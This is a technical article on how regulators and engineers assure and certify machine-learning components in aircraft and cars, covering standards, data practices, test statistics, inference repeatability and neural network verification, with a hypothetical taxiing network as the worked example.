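Salay and colleagues also advise against end-to-end designs, in which one network turns camera images directly into steering commands, because such designs leave assessors without the separate components that ISO 26262 expects them to examine. They doubt that better training data alone can ever make the error rate acceptable at high integrity levels, and would require fault tolerance there. A follow-up report, *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), adapts each requirement in the software part of the standard and proposes new ones to fill gaps.

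ISO 26262 also defines a hazard narrowly, as a potential source of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour. Salay and colleagues gave the example of a driver who stops watching the road because the automated steering seems more capable than it is. The driver is in danger even if the steering works as its designers intended. Salay and colleagues recommended widening the definition to include such cases. ISO was already preparing a separate standard, ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality".

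ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise because a function's specification or performance falls short in particular circumstances, as well as foreseeable misuse. It calls the circumstances that expose a shortcoming *triggering conditions*. For the taxiing network, the shortcoming is that it responds to glare as if it were paint, and the triggering condition is a low sun on wet pavement. The camera, computer and code are all working properly. Developers try to reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones, often by testing many scenarios on the road and in simulation.

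The boundary between the two standards isn't sharp. The missing wet-weather images are a fault under the definitions of Avižienis and colleagues, and Salay and colleagues also count defects in a training set as faults that ISO 26262 could cover. The practical advantage of ISO 21448 is that developers can deal with the glare without first agreeing that the network is broken. The limits on testing remain, however, because finding some hazardous scenarios doesn't show how often the others will occur in service.

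### How far the existing rules can carry a network

The case for applying the existing aviation rules to a trained network is strongest at Level D, where a failure has only minor effects. At this level DO-178C drops the objectives for low-level requirements and structural coverage. Most of the remaining objectives concern high-level requirements, tests against them, and management tasks such as version control. Dmitriev and colleagues go through the remaining objectives and conclude that a frozen network can meet all of them by ordinary methods. Their argument succeeds because Level D omits the objectives that a network cannot meet. A regulator can accept those omissions when the effects of failure are minor.

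*Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel) applies this approach to three versions of a hypothetical system that reads airport signs during taxiing, all built on the same network. The Level D version reads signs aloud to a pilot who can also see them. The Level C version brakes if the aircraft is about to pass a "do not enter" sign and the pilot fails to respond to a warning. The third version helps to steer an aircraft with no pilot and would need Level A or B, as the taxiing network would.

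For the Level D version, the team generated images of signs at four airports with a flight simulator and kept 500, 30% of them for testing. They added about 50 real frames from videos filmed in cockpits. The network had to detect at least 95% of signs correctly, and it scored above 99% on the combined test images.

This is enough to show how a developer would work through the objectives, which was the purpose of the study, but it is weak evidence about the network's accuracy. Even a perfect score on 200 independent images would only rule out error rates above about 1.5% at 95% confidence. The test images also weren't fully independent, because the team studied the network's failures on the simulated ones and kept retraining until the network passed.

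Meeting the objectives on paper also doesn't guarantee approval. In a talk on the same workflow, Schumann acknowledged that there was "no recognized means of compliance" for ML-based systems, even at low criticality. Collins Aerospace has since made progress with the US regulator, the FAA, on its Recommended Cruise Level function, which uses a small neural network to suggest efficient altitudes that pilots are free to ignore. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, report that the FAA approved a document explaining how this Level D function could comply under existing procedures. The company had to supply evidence on the network's training data, operating domain and performance.

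The cruise function is also easier to assure than a perception network because it replaces a conventional algorithm that needed too much computation, whereas no conventional algorithm exists for recognising a centreline in glare. Goodloe argues that ML fits the established process when engineers already know how to build the function conventionally, because they can then specify it precisely and check any output against that specification.

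At Level C, the missing objectives apply again. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Towards Design Assurance Level C for Machine-Learning Airborne Applications*, accept that problems with traceability and coverage prevent approval under the current standards, and they use the system's architecture to help address them. Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, in *Runway Sign Classifier*, apply this approach to the braking version of the sign reader. They run two networks with different designs, which different people built and trained on images from different simulators. A monitor blocks the output if the networks disagree about the type of sign or its position in the image.

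They examined 23 objectives that apply at Level C but not at Level D, with these results:

| Result | Objectives | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Met directly | 14 | Mostly reviews of requirements and tests of the networks |
| Covered by testing the networks instead of the onboard code | 4 | Tests of the executable code |
| Justified by the two networks and the monitor | 5 | Mainly traceability and coverage |

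Their detailed analysis supports this justification for only four of the last five. For the other, an analysis of how software components exchange data and control one another, they say that conventional methods would work but that they did not apply them in the study.

The four remaining objectives are meant to expose unintended functions. The argument for them is that a second network will disagree when the first goes wrong. Different designs and training data make disagreement more likely but don't guarantee it, because two networks that have never seen glare on wet pavement may both mistake it for paint. The team also set the threshold for agreement on position to keep the system available more than 95% of the time, rather than deriving it from a limit on dangerous errors.

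A regulator might not accept that two Level D networks make a Level C system. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA does not allow a lower assurance level simply because an ML component is part of a larger system. Dmitriev and colleagues have a stronger reason, redundancy, but they would still have to persuade EASA that the two networks rarely fail together.

The joint SAE and EUROCAE committee wants to supplement the existing rules with a standard for ML, ARP6983 (ED-324 in EUROCAE's numbering). It would add a development process for the trained model, while DO-178C would still apply to the code. The draft that the committee presented to the FAA in August 2025 covers only frozen models trained by supervised learning, up to Level C (SAE International & EUROCAE, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025). The committee was aiming for publication in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists the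 standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA is concerned that the draft focuses mainly on the development process and too little on evaluating the finished model.

Goodloe takes a stricter view, arguing that the conventional process cannot work without precise specifications and meaningful coverage measures, because testing then cannot show that a system performs its intended function and nothing else. He advises engineers to build the systems they can specify and leave the rest to research for now. Salay and colleagues would reply that this excludes perception, the task for which vehicles most need ML, and that relaxed requirements combined with fault tolerance are a reasonable alternative.

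The disagreement is narrower than it looks because the answer depends on the integrity level. At Level D the existing rules are workable, and the Collins case suggests a regulator will accept their use. At Level C the gaps are specific enough for a supplement to address, though no finished standard does so yet. At Levels A and B Goodloe is right for now. The committee's draft stops at Level C, and Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will not initially accept ML components at the two highest levels. A network that steers a taxiing aircraft by itself has no established route to approval, so its developer would have to make safety depend less on it.

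### Can a deployed model simply be correct?

According to the committee's slides from August 2025, an ML model, once deployed, is software and is "either correct and qualified" or "incorrect and not qualified". The wording allows a qualified model to have open problem reports, which are records of known problems the developer has not fixed. Whether the statement is true depends on what "correct" means.

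The statement is reasonable if it means that the onboard code implements the trained network. Back-to-back tests and conventional verification can establish whether the code matches the model within the agreed tolerance.

If correctness means that the model gives the right output for every input in its operating domain, almost no perception network would qualify. Salay and colleagues note that ML models rarely achieve correctness even on their own test data, and that designers must assume they will fail periodically. The taxiing network misjudges some frames, so it is incorrect by this definition.

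The committee probably means that a correct model satisfies its stated requirements, including a limit on errors. The same slide describes safety in ML as a matter of "performance at thresholds and error acceptance". Under a requirement of 99.9% accuracy, the taxiing network is correct and qualified, and it is still wrong on 36 frames an hour. The network either qualifies or does not, but the evidence for that decision is a measured error rate with a margin of uncertainty. The rate also applies only to the conditions in which engineers measured it, so the same weights could satisfy the requirement at a dry desert airport and violate it at a rainy coastal one.

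The statement is still useful as a rule about responsibility. A developer cannot excuse a failure to meet the requirements by pointing out that the component learned its behaviour. As a description of the model, however, it does not distinguish a program with no known wrong outputs from one whose wrong outputs are rare enough to accept. An engineer who designs the rest of the aircraft needs to know which kind the component is.

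### Where non-determinism comes from

Non-determinism, another common explanation for the trouble with ML, means that the same input can give different outputs on different runs. This explanation combines several effects with different causes, some of which end before the aircraft moves. EUROCAE's page for the joint committee attributes "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" to AI systems, in contrast to other avionics software.

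Training is the most obvious source of randomness. Developers typically start from random weights and show the examples in a random order. Salay and colleagues note that retraining on the same data can therefore produce a network with very different weights, even if it behaves like the first. This makes it hard to reuse an old safety assessment after retraining. Once the developer freezes the weights, this randomness no longer affects the model, but the safety evidence has to refer to those particular weights.

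The order of arithmetic is a subtler source. Computers store most fractions and very large numbers in *floating point*, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds after every operation. In double precision, the common 64-bit format, a number has 53 significant binary digits. Between 2⁵³, which is about 9 × 10¹⁵, and 2⁵⁴ the format can represent only even whole numbers, and 10¹⁶ falls in this range. Adding the same three numbers in two different orders gives two different answers:

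(10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1

10¹⁶ + (−10¹⁶ + 1) = 10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶ = 0

On the second line, the exact value of −10¹⁶ + 1 is −9,999,999,999,999,999, which lies halfway between two numbers that the format can represent. The usual rule for ties rounds it to −10¹⁶, so the 1 is lost before the last addition. A network adds up thousands of positive and negative products that partly cancel, so it loses digits in the same way, though normally on a far smaller scale.

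Rounding can cause non-determinism only if the order of addition changes, which parallel hardware allows. A graphics processor (GPU) divides a long sum among many small processors and then combines their partial results. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four numbers. When the GPU has one such sum to do, it may give a + b to one processor and c + d to another, and then add the two results. When it has four sums to do, it may give each processor whole sums and add a, b, c and d in sequence.

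The order can therefore depend on how much other work arrives at the same moment. Companies that run large language models (LLMs) process requests from many users in batches, and the size of a batch changes constantly. According to *Vosti* (2026), such a service needs both repeatable arithmetic and software that supplies the same data each time when it schedules requests and stores intermediate results. *DiFR* (2025) describes another dependence on the batch in models that send each piece of text to one of several specialised subnetworks. The choice of subnetwork can depend on what else is in the batch.

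Results also vary between processors. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports that repeated runs on one device typically give the same result, but GPUs of different designs may add numbers in different orders. Specialised circuits in Nvidia GPUs also round differently from one generation to the next, in ways Nvidia has not officially documented.

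The last source is deliberate random choice. An LLM calculates a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word) and usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Developers can make the choice repeatable by always taking the most probable token or by fixing the seed, the number that starts the random number generator. The taxiing network makes no random choice because it outputs a single calculated distance.

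### What repeatable inference costs

A rounding difference would normally be far too small to affect the taxiing network's steering, although it could change a decision that depends on whether a value is above or below a threshold. LLMs are more sensitive because each token they produce becomes part of the next input. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the answer may then differ. Zhao and colleagues cite work on hosted models in which scores on a task differed by up to 70% between supposedly identical runs.

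In 2025, the company Thinking Machines Lab showed how to remove much of this variation with *batch-invariant* calculation, which adds the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. *DiFR* notes that this method gives identical results as long as the model, software and device stay the same. It is slower, because the GPU can no longer divide up each batch in the fastest way. *LLM-42* (2026) measured the slowdown on a system handling eleven requests at once. When just one request needed repeatable output, the whole batch had to use the slower method, and total output fell by 56% to about 415 tokens per second.

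Zhao and colleagues found a cheaper method. They observed that most of the fast GPU routines give a request the same result wherever it sits in a batch, provided that the size of the batch stays the same. Their system, CoRun, therefore processes each user's prompt on its own. It then generates the answers in batches of a fixed size, filling empty places with dummy entries, and ties the random numbers to the request instead of its place in the batch. They compared the time for one step of generation with 32 requests:

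| Method | Time per step | Repeatable when the batch changes? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.4 ms | No |
| Batch-invariant | 88.4 ms | Yes |
| CoRun | 32.6 ms | Yes |

In the reported tests, CoRun produced 15% to 324% more output than batch-invariant methods. It was slower per step than the standard method, and its guarantee holds only when the hardware, software and settings stay the same.

An aircraft can avoid most of this overhead if the taxiing network has its own processor and handles one fixed-size image at a time, because other users' requests then cannot change the order of its additions. The remaining risk is replacing the hardware, since a newer GPU may give slightly different results. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA expects the onboard platform to stay consistent with the one engineers validated, and that any change requires them to analyze which evidence they must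 renew.

### Repeatable and still wrong

A frozen model is a deterministic mathematical function, because with fixed weights w each image x has exactly one value of f(x; w). The system that runs the model may be non-deterministic, but engineers can prevent this by fixing the hardware, the software, the order of the arithmetic and any random seeds. For a network like the one in the taxiing aircraft, non-determinism is therefore a manageable engineering problem and a poor reason to say that conventional rules cannot apply.

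Bezzecchi and colleagues go further and describe the outputs of ML systems as "neither random nor unpredictable". The outputs need not be random, but they are predictable only in a statistical sense, for inputs that resemble the training data. Nobody can work out the estimate for a particular new image from the requirements, and the only way to learn it is to run the network. By contrast, an engineer can predict from the steering controller's specification what it will do with an estimate of 2 metres.

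Repeatability also applies only to identical inputs, which an aircraft hardly ever receives. Two frames taken a tenth of a second apart differ in viewpoint, light and camera noise, and even small changes to an image can alter a network's output. A failure rate still makes sense for a deterministic network because the frames it receives depend on the weather and the time of day.

Suppose the network places the aircraft 6 metres from its true position in one glare-filled frame. An engineer who replays the recording will get the same wrong estimate every time. This helps in an investigation, because the engineer can reproduce the error and check whether retraining has removed it. In service, however, every aircraft carrying the network has the same fault. Installing a second copy on a second computer would guard against a broken processor, but both copies would make the same 6-metre error on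 that frame.

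## Preventing faults through requirements, data and training

A developer cannot trace a network's weights back to requirements, but can control the data that shapes them and measure the result. EASA calls this *learning assurance*. Its definition, quoted by Bezzecchi and colleagues, covers all planned and systematic actions that show, with adequate confidence, that errors in the learning process "have been identified and corrected". The finished component must satisfy its requirements at a stated level of performance. It must also generalise to inputs it was not trained on and be robust to small disturbances.

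EASA worked out the process with Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops vision systems for aircraft. Its diagram is shaped like a W. Engineers work down the first stroke from the system's requirements to the data and training, then verify the trained model on the way up. On the second downstroke they turn the model into onboard code, and on the last upstroke they test the code, the computer and the aircraft.

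The details are in EASA's concept paper, which is guidance that the agency issues ahead of formal rules. One of the use cases in Issue 02, from 2024, is an automatic taxiing system that EASA studied with Boeing. The hypothetical taxiing network can follow the same steps.

### Defining the operating domain and the requirements

The team first specifies the conditions in which the network has to work, called its operating domain. For example, the domain might be taxiways with a painted centreline at a list of named airports, at up to 10 metres per second, by day and night, in rain and light fog, but not in snow. Excluding snow means the team doesn't have to collect images of it, but a person or a system has to detect when snow starts to fall and stop the aircraft from using the network.

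The performance requirements come from the hazard analysis. The wheels leave the pavement when the aircraft is 5 metres from the line. If the team reserves 2 metres for wind and imperfect steering, the estimate may be wrong by up to 3 metres. One bad frame is harmless, so the team defines a dangerous error as an estimate more than 3 metres out for ten frames in a row, during which the aircraft rolls 10 metres.

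The team sets a separate limit on dangerous errors for each condition, for example that fewer than 1% of journeys in that condition may contain one. A limit on the average rate across all journeys could be met by a network that always fails in a rare condition. Suppose one journey in a hundred takes place on wet pavement under a low sun, and the network makes a dangerous error on every one of those journeys but on no others. Only 1% of all journeys would then contain a dangerous error.

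The consequences of an error matter as well as its frequency. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that reads road signs. If the car misses a stop sign, it may enter a junction at speed. If it obeys a sign meant only for vehicles leaving a motorway, it may brake abruptly on the main carriageway. A single accuracy score counts each as one wrong answer and does not show which the car is more likely to make.

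### Counting the conditions

To set limits per condition, the team needs a list of conditions. A short one for the taxiing network has four factors:

| Factor | Values | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Light | High sun, low sun, overcast, dusk, night | 5 |
| Weather | Dry, wet pavement, falling rain, fog | 4 |
| Centreline | Fresh, worn, partly covered | 3 |
| Camera lens | Clean, dirty, wet | 3 |

This gives 5 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 180 combinations. A few, such as low sun in fog, hardly ever occur, but the list is also far from complete. Adding two kinds of pavement and three shapes of line (straight, bend and junction) raises the number to 1,080.

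The 3/r rule works per journey as well as per hour. To rule out an error rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence, the team therefore needs about 300 journeys without a dangerous error for each combination. The 180 combinations need 54,000 journeys in total. At 15 minutes each, these take 13,500 hours and produce 486 million frames, but they count as only 54,000 samples in this calculation because frames from the same journey are so alike.

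Even this plan is too optimistic, because it allows no errors. Suppose the network is ten times better than required, with a true rate of 0.1% in every combination. It would still make at least one dangerous error in about 47 of the 180 tests. With 1,000 journeys per combination, the team can accept up to four errors in each and still show that the rate is below 1%. The same network would then probably fail in no more than one or two combinations, but the testing requires 180,000 journeys, or 45,000 hours of taxiing. The 95% confidence applies to each combination separately, and being 95% confident about all 180 at once requires still more journeys.

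Engineers can cut the number of combinations by requiring only that every pair of values occurs together at least once. Twenty well-chosen combinations are enough for the four factors in the table. One of them will have a low sun on wet pavement, so the team would probably discover the glare problem. But that pair appears only once, with one state of the centreline and one of the lens, so the team may never see a failure that occurs only when the paint is also worn. Pairwise selection is a good way to search for faults, but it doesn't give an error rate for the 160 combinations left out.

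A simulator can produce images of rare combinations with little effort, but their value depends on how realistically it renders surfaces such as wet asphalt. Factors that nobody listed are a harder problem. For example, workers sometimes cover an old centreline with black paint that shines in the rain. If the table omits this factor, the team can collect images for every combination and still have none that show it.

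### Specifying and checking the data

Covering every condition and matching real service are different aims. A random sample of 54,000 journeys from ordinary operations would match service well, but a condition that occurs once in 10,000 journeys would appear only about five times. The team therefore collects rare conditions deliberately. The collection then no longer reflects how often each condition occurs, so the team has to restore the proportions when it calculates the overall error rate:

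overall rate = p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … + p₁₈₀q₁₈₀

Here pᵢ is the share of real journeys in condition i, and qᵢ is the error rate measured in that condition. The shares need separate evidence, such as weather records and airport schedules. If wet evenings are twice as common as the team assumed, their contribution to the overall error rate doubles.

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA requires developers to define the quality of the data in advance, including its completeness, accuracy and correct labelling, and then to verify the data against that definition. Labels need particularly careful checking. For example, the team might calculate the true distance from the centreline with a satellite receiver on the aircraft's roof. If the receiver is 2 metres to the right of the camera and nobody corrects for this, every label is wrong by 2 metres. The network will learn this error and still score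 very well on the test images, because their labels contain the same error. The team can find the fault only by checking some labels another way, such as with a tape measure.

The team also has to divide the data into training images to adjust the weights, validation images to choose between candidate networks, and test images to measure the performance of the chosen network. If it assigns frames to these sets at random, the test set will contain frames taken a tenth of a second after frames in the training set. These frames are nearly identical, so the test can overestimate how well the network handles new images. It is better to keep all frames from a journey in the same set, and better still to reserve all images from some airports for the test.

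Developers must also record how they produced each version of the model, from the raw data to the final weights. If an aircraft later goes off course on a wet evening, investigators can then check whether the training set included similar conditions.

### Training the network and testing it on held-out data

Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that applicants who want credit from EASA for the training process must qualify the tools they used, which means showing that the tools can be trusted for that purpose. Despite the name "learning assurance", EASA prefers applicants to depend on the training environment as little as possible and to concentrate on the frozen model it produces. Most of the evidence for the taxiing network would therefore come from the held-out test.

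A test set provides weaker evidence once the team has used its results to change the network. Suppose the network makes too many errors at dusk, and the team adds dusk images and retrains. After several rounds of retraining and testing on the same test images, the team may simply have found a network that suits those images. The team needs fresh test data for the final measurement, which can double the cost of collection if the first attempt fails.

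Testing on ordinary images does not show how the network reacts to small disturbances. EASA also expects evidence on noise and abnormal situations. The team can add noise to a frame, darken it slightly or shift it by a few pixels, and measure how far the estimate moves. If a change that a person would hardly notice moves the estimate by 3 metres, the network fails, however well it scored on the original frame. Some properties can be proved mathematically for every disturbance up to a given size.

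EASA also requires explainability for both engineers and users. Engineers must be able to investigate why the model gave a certain output, for instance with a heat map of the pixels that influenced it most. A heat map might show that a strip of glare influenced the output, but not how often this happens. Pilots and other users must get enough information to judge whether to rely on the output.

### Why generalisation bounds are too loose

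A network that does well on its training images may have done little more than memorise them. A *generalisation bound* is a mathematical limit on how much higher the network's error rate can be on new images than on its training images. EASA calls for quantified bounds in its objectives, and Bezzecchi and colleagues say that applicants typically provide them by combining theory with extensive testing.

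The simplest bound treats the network as one choice from a finite list of H possible networks. With n independent training images, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

true error rate ≤ training error rate + √[(ln H + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

The ln H term accounts for choosing the network after seeing the data, because with enough candidates, one will fit the images by luck. A network with a million weights, each 32 bits long, can take 2 to the power of 32 million forms, so ln H is about 22 million. With 100,000 images and a δ of 0.05, the square root comes to about 10.5. The bound therefore limits the error rate to 1,050%, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 100%. Bringing the square root down to one percentage point would take about 110 billion images.

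A held-out test avoids this penalty because the team fixes the network before looking at the test images, so there is only one candidate and ln H is zero. With 100,000 independent test images, the same formula gives a margin of 0.4 percentage points. Mathematicians have also found much tighter bounds based on the training data, for example by working out how far a network can be compressed without changing its behaviour. Some of these fall below 100% for real networks, but a held-out test usually gives a smaller and more useful bound.

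Both calculations assume that the images in service come from the same distribution as the images in the data set. A network trained and tested only in dry weather can have a tight bound and still fail in wet weather. For the taxiing network, it is therefore more important that the data represent service conditions than that the bound is tight.

EASA managed Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), a two-year research project on these problems. Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis studied the representativeness of data, guarantees of generalisation and the robustness of models. EASA (2024) reports that they tried and assessed methods and tools on complex aviation use cases, and proposed a general development pipeline that puts the W-shaped process into practice. The agency presents these results as methods and tools for applicants, not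 as a fixed amount of data or a required bound, so an applicant presumably still has to justify both case by case.

### Verifying again on the aircraft's hardware

The second half of the W begins when the team converts the trained network into onboard code. The back-to-back tests described earlier can compare the network with the code on stored images, but these bypass the camera and much of the processing between the lens and the network. Suppose the training software shrinks each picture by averaging neighbouring pixels, while the onboard software keeps only every fourth pixel. Thin worn paint may then disappear from the onboard picture, even though the weights are identical.

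Bezzecchi and colleagues therefore argue that engineers have to assess the onboard model's fidelity to the trained one after integration, because they cannot check it by examining the software and hardware separately. For the taxiing network, that means repeating the tests, again condition by condition, with the real camera, lens and computer. If the team stores the weights with fewer digits to save memory, the average error may hardly change while the error at night, when the images have little contrast, increases sharply.

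### How AMLAS and ISO/PAS 8800 differ

Paterson and colleagues work at the University of York, where they developed a method called Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS). Its six stages match the W-shaped process closely:

| Step for the taxiing network | Place in the W | AMLAS stage |
|---|---|---|
| State the network's role and operating domain | System requirements | 1. Safety assurance scoping |
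| Set error limits per condition | Requirements for the ML component | 2. Requirements assurance |
| Specify, collect and check images | Data management | 3. Data management assurance |
| Train the network and choose a version | Training | 4. Model learning assurance |
| Test on held-out images | Verification of the trained model | 5. Model verification assurance |
| Install on the aircraft and test again | Implementation and second verification | 6. Model deployment assurance |

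EASA's process produces evidence for each objective on a regulator's list, while AMLAS produces a safety case for the ML component. For each stage, AMLAS supplies an argument pattern, a template that the developer fills in with the claims and evidence for a particular system. The stages are also iterative, so after a failed test in stage 5, the team may go back to change a requirement in stage 2 and collect more data in stage 3.

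A list of objectives is easier to audit than a safety argument, and two assessors are more likely to agree on whether a developer has met it. But a developer could meet every objective without explaining why together they make the aircraft safe. AMLAS requires that explanation. Paterson and colleagues stress that a safety claim holds only in a stated context and differs from a claim about a model's performance. However, a fluent argument can make weak evidence hard to notice. When a completed template claims that the data are sufficient, that claim is only as strong as the evidence for it, such as the number of wet evenings in the data.

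Carmakers have a counterpart in ISO/PAS 8800, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in December 2024 as a "publicly available specification", a type of document it can issue faster than a full standard. ISO/PAS 8800 extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI in road vehicles, so it deals both with faults and with functions that perform inadequately when nothing is broken. It covers safety requirements, data sets, development, verification and measures during operation, and like AMLAS it calls for an argument that connects the evidence to the safety claim. A carmaker and an aircraft maker following their respective documents would do much the same work on glare, but the carmaker would find it easier to classify glare as a hazard because ISO 21448 already covers such hazards.

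### The unfinished aviation standard

The joint standard ED-324/ARP6983 is the aviation industry's own version of the W-shaped process. Its seventh draft, which SAE International and EUROCAE presented in August 2025, covers crewed and uncrewed aircraft and air traffic management. The draft is limited to frozen, supervised models up to Level C and leaves out information security and human factors.

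A developer has to complete the usual hazard analysis before using the draft, and the objectives become more demanding as the effects of a failure get worse. The committee chose not to change the existing standards, which should make the addition easier for regulators to adopt.

ED-324 is not yet finished. The first SAE ballot, which ended in April 2025, received about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE opened its own consultation that August, and the committee planned a second SAE ballot for March 2026. The standard was originally due in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), posted that month, still lists it as under development. The committee's page at EUROCAE gives June 2027 as the target for the supporting information and worked use cases, so even if the standard meets its new target of December 2026, its first users will have to work without them. A second issue is supposed to cover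 more techniques, such as reinforcement learning.

### What EASA and the FAA require now

EASA is turning its guidance into regulation. Its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, was published in November 2025 and gives detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act. According to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026), the proposal covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics. Public comments closed in March 2026, and in September EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general framework to specific areas of aviation.

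The first proposal covers only systems that assist people or cooperate with them, which EASA calls Levels 1 and 2. These levels describe how much the AI does without a human and are separate from the software levels A to E. Level 3 is advanced automation, where the human may be somewhere else or absent. An aircraft that taxis with nobody steering would probably be Level 3. EASA (2026) explores this level in Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper, which it released in June for comment until 12 August. The new issue also adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and logic. The paper remains guidance, so there is still no rule for Level 3 systems.

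EASA wants an industry standard that developers can use to comply with the new rules. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the agency's main worry about the draft standard, ED-324, is that it will come too late.

The FAA started from individual products instead. When a project raises a question that existing rules don't settle, the agency and the applicant agree on an answer in an *issue paper*. The FAA wants to begin with low-criticality functions and move to more critical ones as it gains experience. It has no general rules for ML, and Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* describes both regulators as still developing guidance. A final report in the US transport department's library, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), also finds uncertainty about how to certify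 such systems with confidence.

The FAA's concern that ED-324 emphasises process over the finished product follows from this approach. In meetings with industry, the agency has listed six characteristics of a trained model that it expects applicants to address: precision, behaviour inside and outside the operating domain, expected error, level of confidence in the output, sensitivity to small changes in the input, and completeness of the data. Applicants would set a requirement for each and show that the deployed system meets it. Ford, interviewed in Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future*, would likewise verify a function "by its behavior and its effect on system safety", whether or not it contains a neural network.

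The two regulators are closer than the labels "process" and "product" suggest. The FAA has tried the W-shaped process in a joint study of Daedalean's visual landing system. AVweb's *Daedalean Concluded a Joint Research Project with the FAA* (2022), a company press release, reports that the test aircraft flew eighteen approaches over familiar and unfamiliar runways, and that the system detected a runway absent from its training set at a distance of almost 5 kilometres. This is encouraging, but even eighteen faultless approaches would rule out only failure rates above about 15%, so the study was more useful as a trial of the paperwork than as evidence of reliability.

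### Whether regulators have certified anything

As of October 2025, no safety-critical AI had been certified for civil aviation, according to *Daedalean PilotEye*, an article from AOPA, the US association of aircraft owners and pilots. The leading candidate was PilotEye, which uses a camera and a neural network to look for gliders, birds and other traffic and alert the pilot. In June 2025, the trade publication AIN reported in *Situational intelligence certifiable AI empowering pilots* that Daedalean was seeking Level C approval from the FAA and EASA together, had completed two of four audits, and expected a certificate by the end of the year.

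No certificate appears to have followed. In January 2026 the defence company Destinus (2026) announced that it had bought Daedalean for 180 million Swiss francs. The announcement describes Daedalean's technologies as "certified" but names no certificate, product or authority. Destinus says civil aviation work will continue, although it has put Daedalean's former chief executive in charge of military programmes.

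Collins Aerospace's cruise-level function has got furthest with a regulator, at Level D. The FAA has approved the compliance method for several of the agency's equipment standards, but there is no public sign that it has approved a product containing the network. As far as the public record shows, regulators have agreed on a route at Level D, one company has attempted Level C, and nobody has a certified ML function at either level.

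### Process evidence and the failure-rate target

The best argument for prevention is that no guard can make a bad network useful. Suppose the taxiing network fails every wet evening and a monitor always applies the brakes in time. Nobody gets hurt, but the aircraft can't taxi on wet evenings, and it blocks the taxiway whenever it tries. Only better data or a narrower operating domain will solve this. Engineers also need the work on requirements and data to find out what a guard should detect. If a guard can perceive its surroundings only through its own ML model, engineers have to specify, train and test that model too.

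The objection is that a developer can follow every step and still have no idea how often the network will fail. A team can document its data perfectly, for example, and never think of blacked-out paint. Conventional software has the same weakness in principle, but the safety record of airliners provides the missing evidence, and careful training has no comparable record.

Defenders of learning assurance can reply that it includes measurement. EASA asks developers to measure performance on independent data and quantify generalisation, and the committee describes ED-324 as performance-based. The taxiing team's 1,000 journeys per condition put an upper limit on the error rate regardless of how the network was developed, provided that the journeys resemble real service. For advice that a pilot can check and ignore, a limit of 1% may well be enough.

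This is far too weak for steering. The target of 10⁻⁶ per hour allows one departure from the pavement in 4 million 15-minute journeys, and a dangerous-error rate of 1% is 40,000 times higher. The team could close part of the gap with more testing, but closing most of it would depend on confidence in the training process, and no training process has yet justified that much confidence.

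## Proving properties of a trained network

The taxiing team's test journeys could only show that dangerous errors occur on fewer than about 1% of journeys, because each journey is a single sample. A mathematical proof covers every input in a set, including images that no camera has taken. If engineers could prove that the network never makes a dangerous error, they would need far less test driving to support the target.

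*Neural network verification* is the search for such proofs. An engineer gives a program, called a verifier, a trained network f, a set X of inputs and a property P. The verifier tries to establish that

for every x in X, f(x) satisfies P

The steering controller's specification has the same form, with X as the starting condition and P as the required result. The verifier may find a proof, find a counterexample (an input in X whose output violates P), or run out of time, which leaves the question open. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a proof is much harder to check.

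### Adversarial examples and local robustness

An *adversarial example* is an input that a network handled correctly until someone changed it very slightly, sometimes too slightly for a person to notice.

Tiny changes to many pixels can add up to a large change in a network's output. Suppose the taxiing network's input image has 10,000 pixels, and changing any pixel by one brightness level out of 255 moves the estimate by 0.5 millimetres. Camera noise brightens some pixels and darkens others at random, so the effects mostly cancel and the estimate typically moves by about 5 centimetres. An attacker who knows the network can choose whether to brighten or darken each pixel so that all the effects add together, moving the estimate by 5 metres without changing any pixel by more than one level.

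*Local robustness* is the absence of such examples near a given input, and it is the property that researchers most often try to prove. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, call a network δ-locally-robust at an input x if it assigns the same label to x and to every x′ for which

|xᵢ − x′ᵢ| ≤ δ for every pixel i

The taxiing network outputs a distance instead of a label, so its engineers might require that f(x′) stays within half a metre of f(x). Testing cannot prove this, because even a tiny image of 128 pixels has 3¹²⁸, or about 10⁶¹, versions in which each pixel stays the same or moves up or down by one level.

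Local robustness matters most where someone may tamper with the input. Ordinary noise is very unlikely to produce the worst combination of changes, so a network can fail a local robustness test and still perform well on images from a noisy camera.

### A proof with two neurons

A network with one input and two neurons is small enough to verify by hand. Each neuron uses ReLU (rectified linear unit), the function that replaces negative values with zero. Let x lie between −1 and 1, and let the output be

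y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

Suppose the property to prove is that y never exceeds 1.5.

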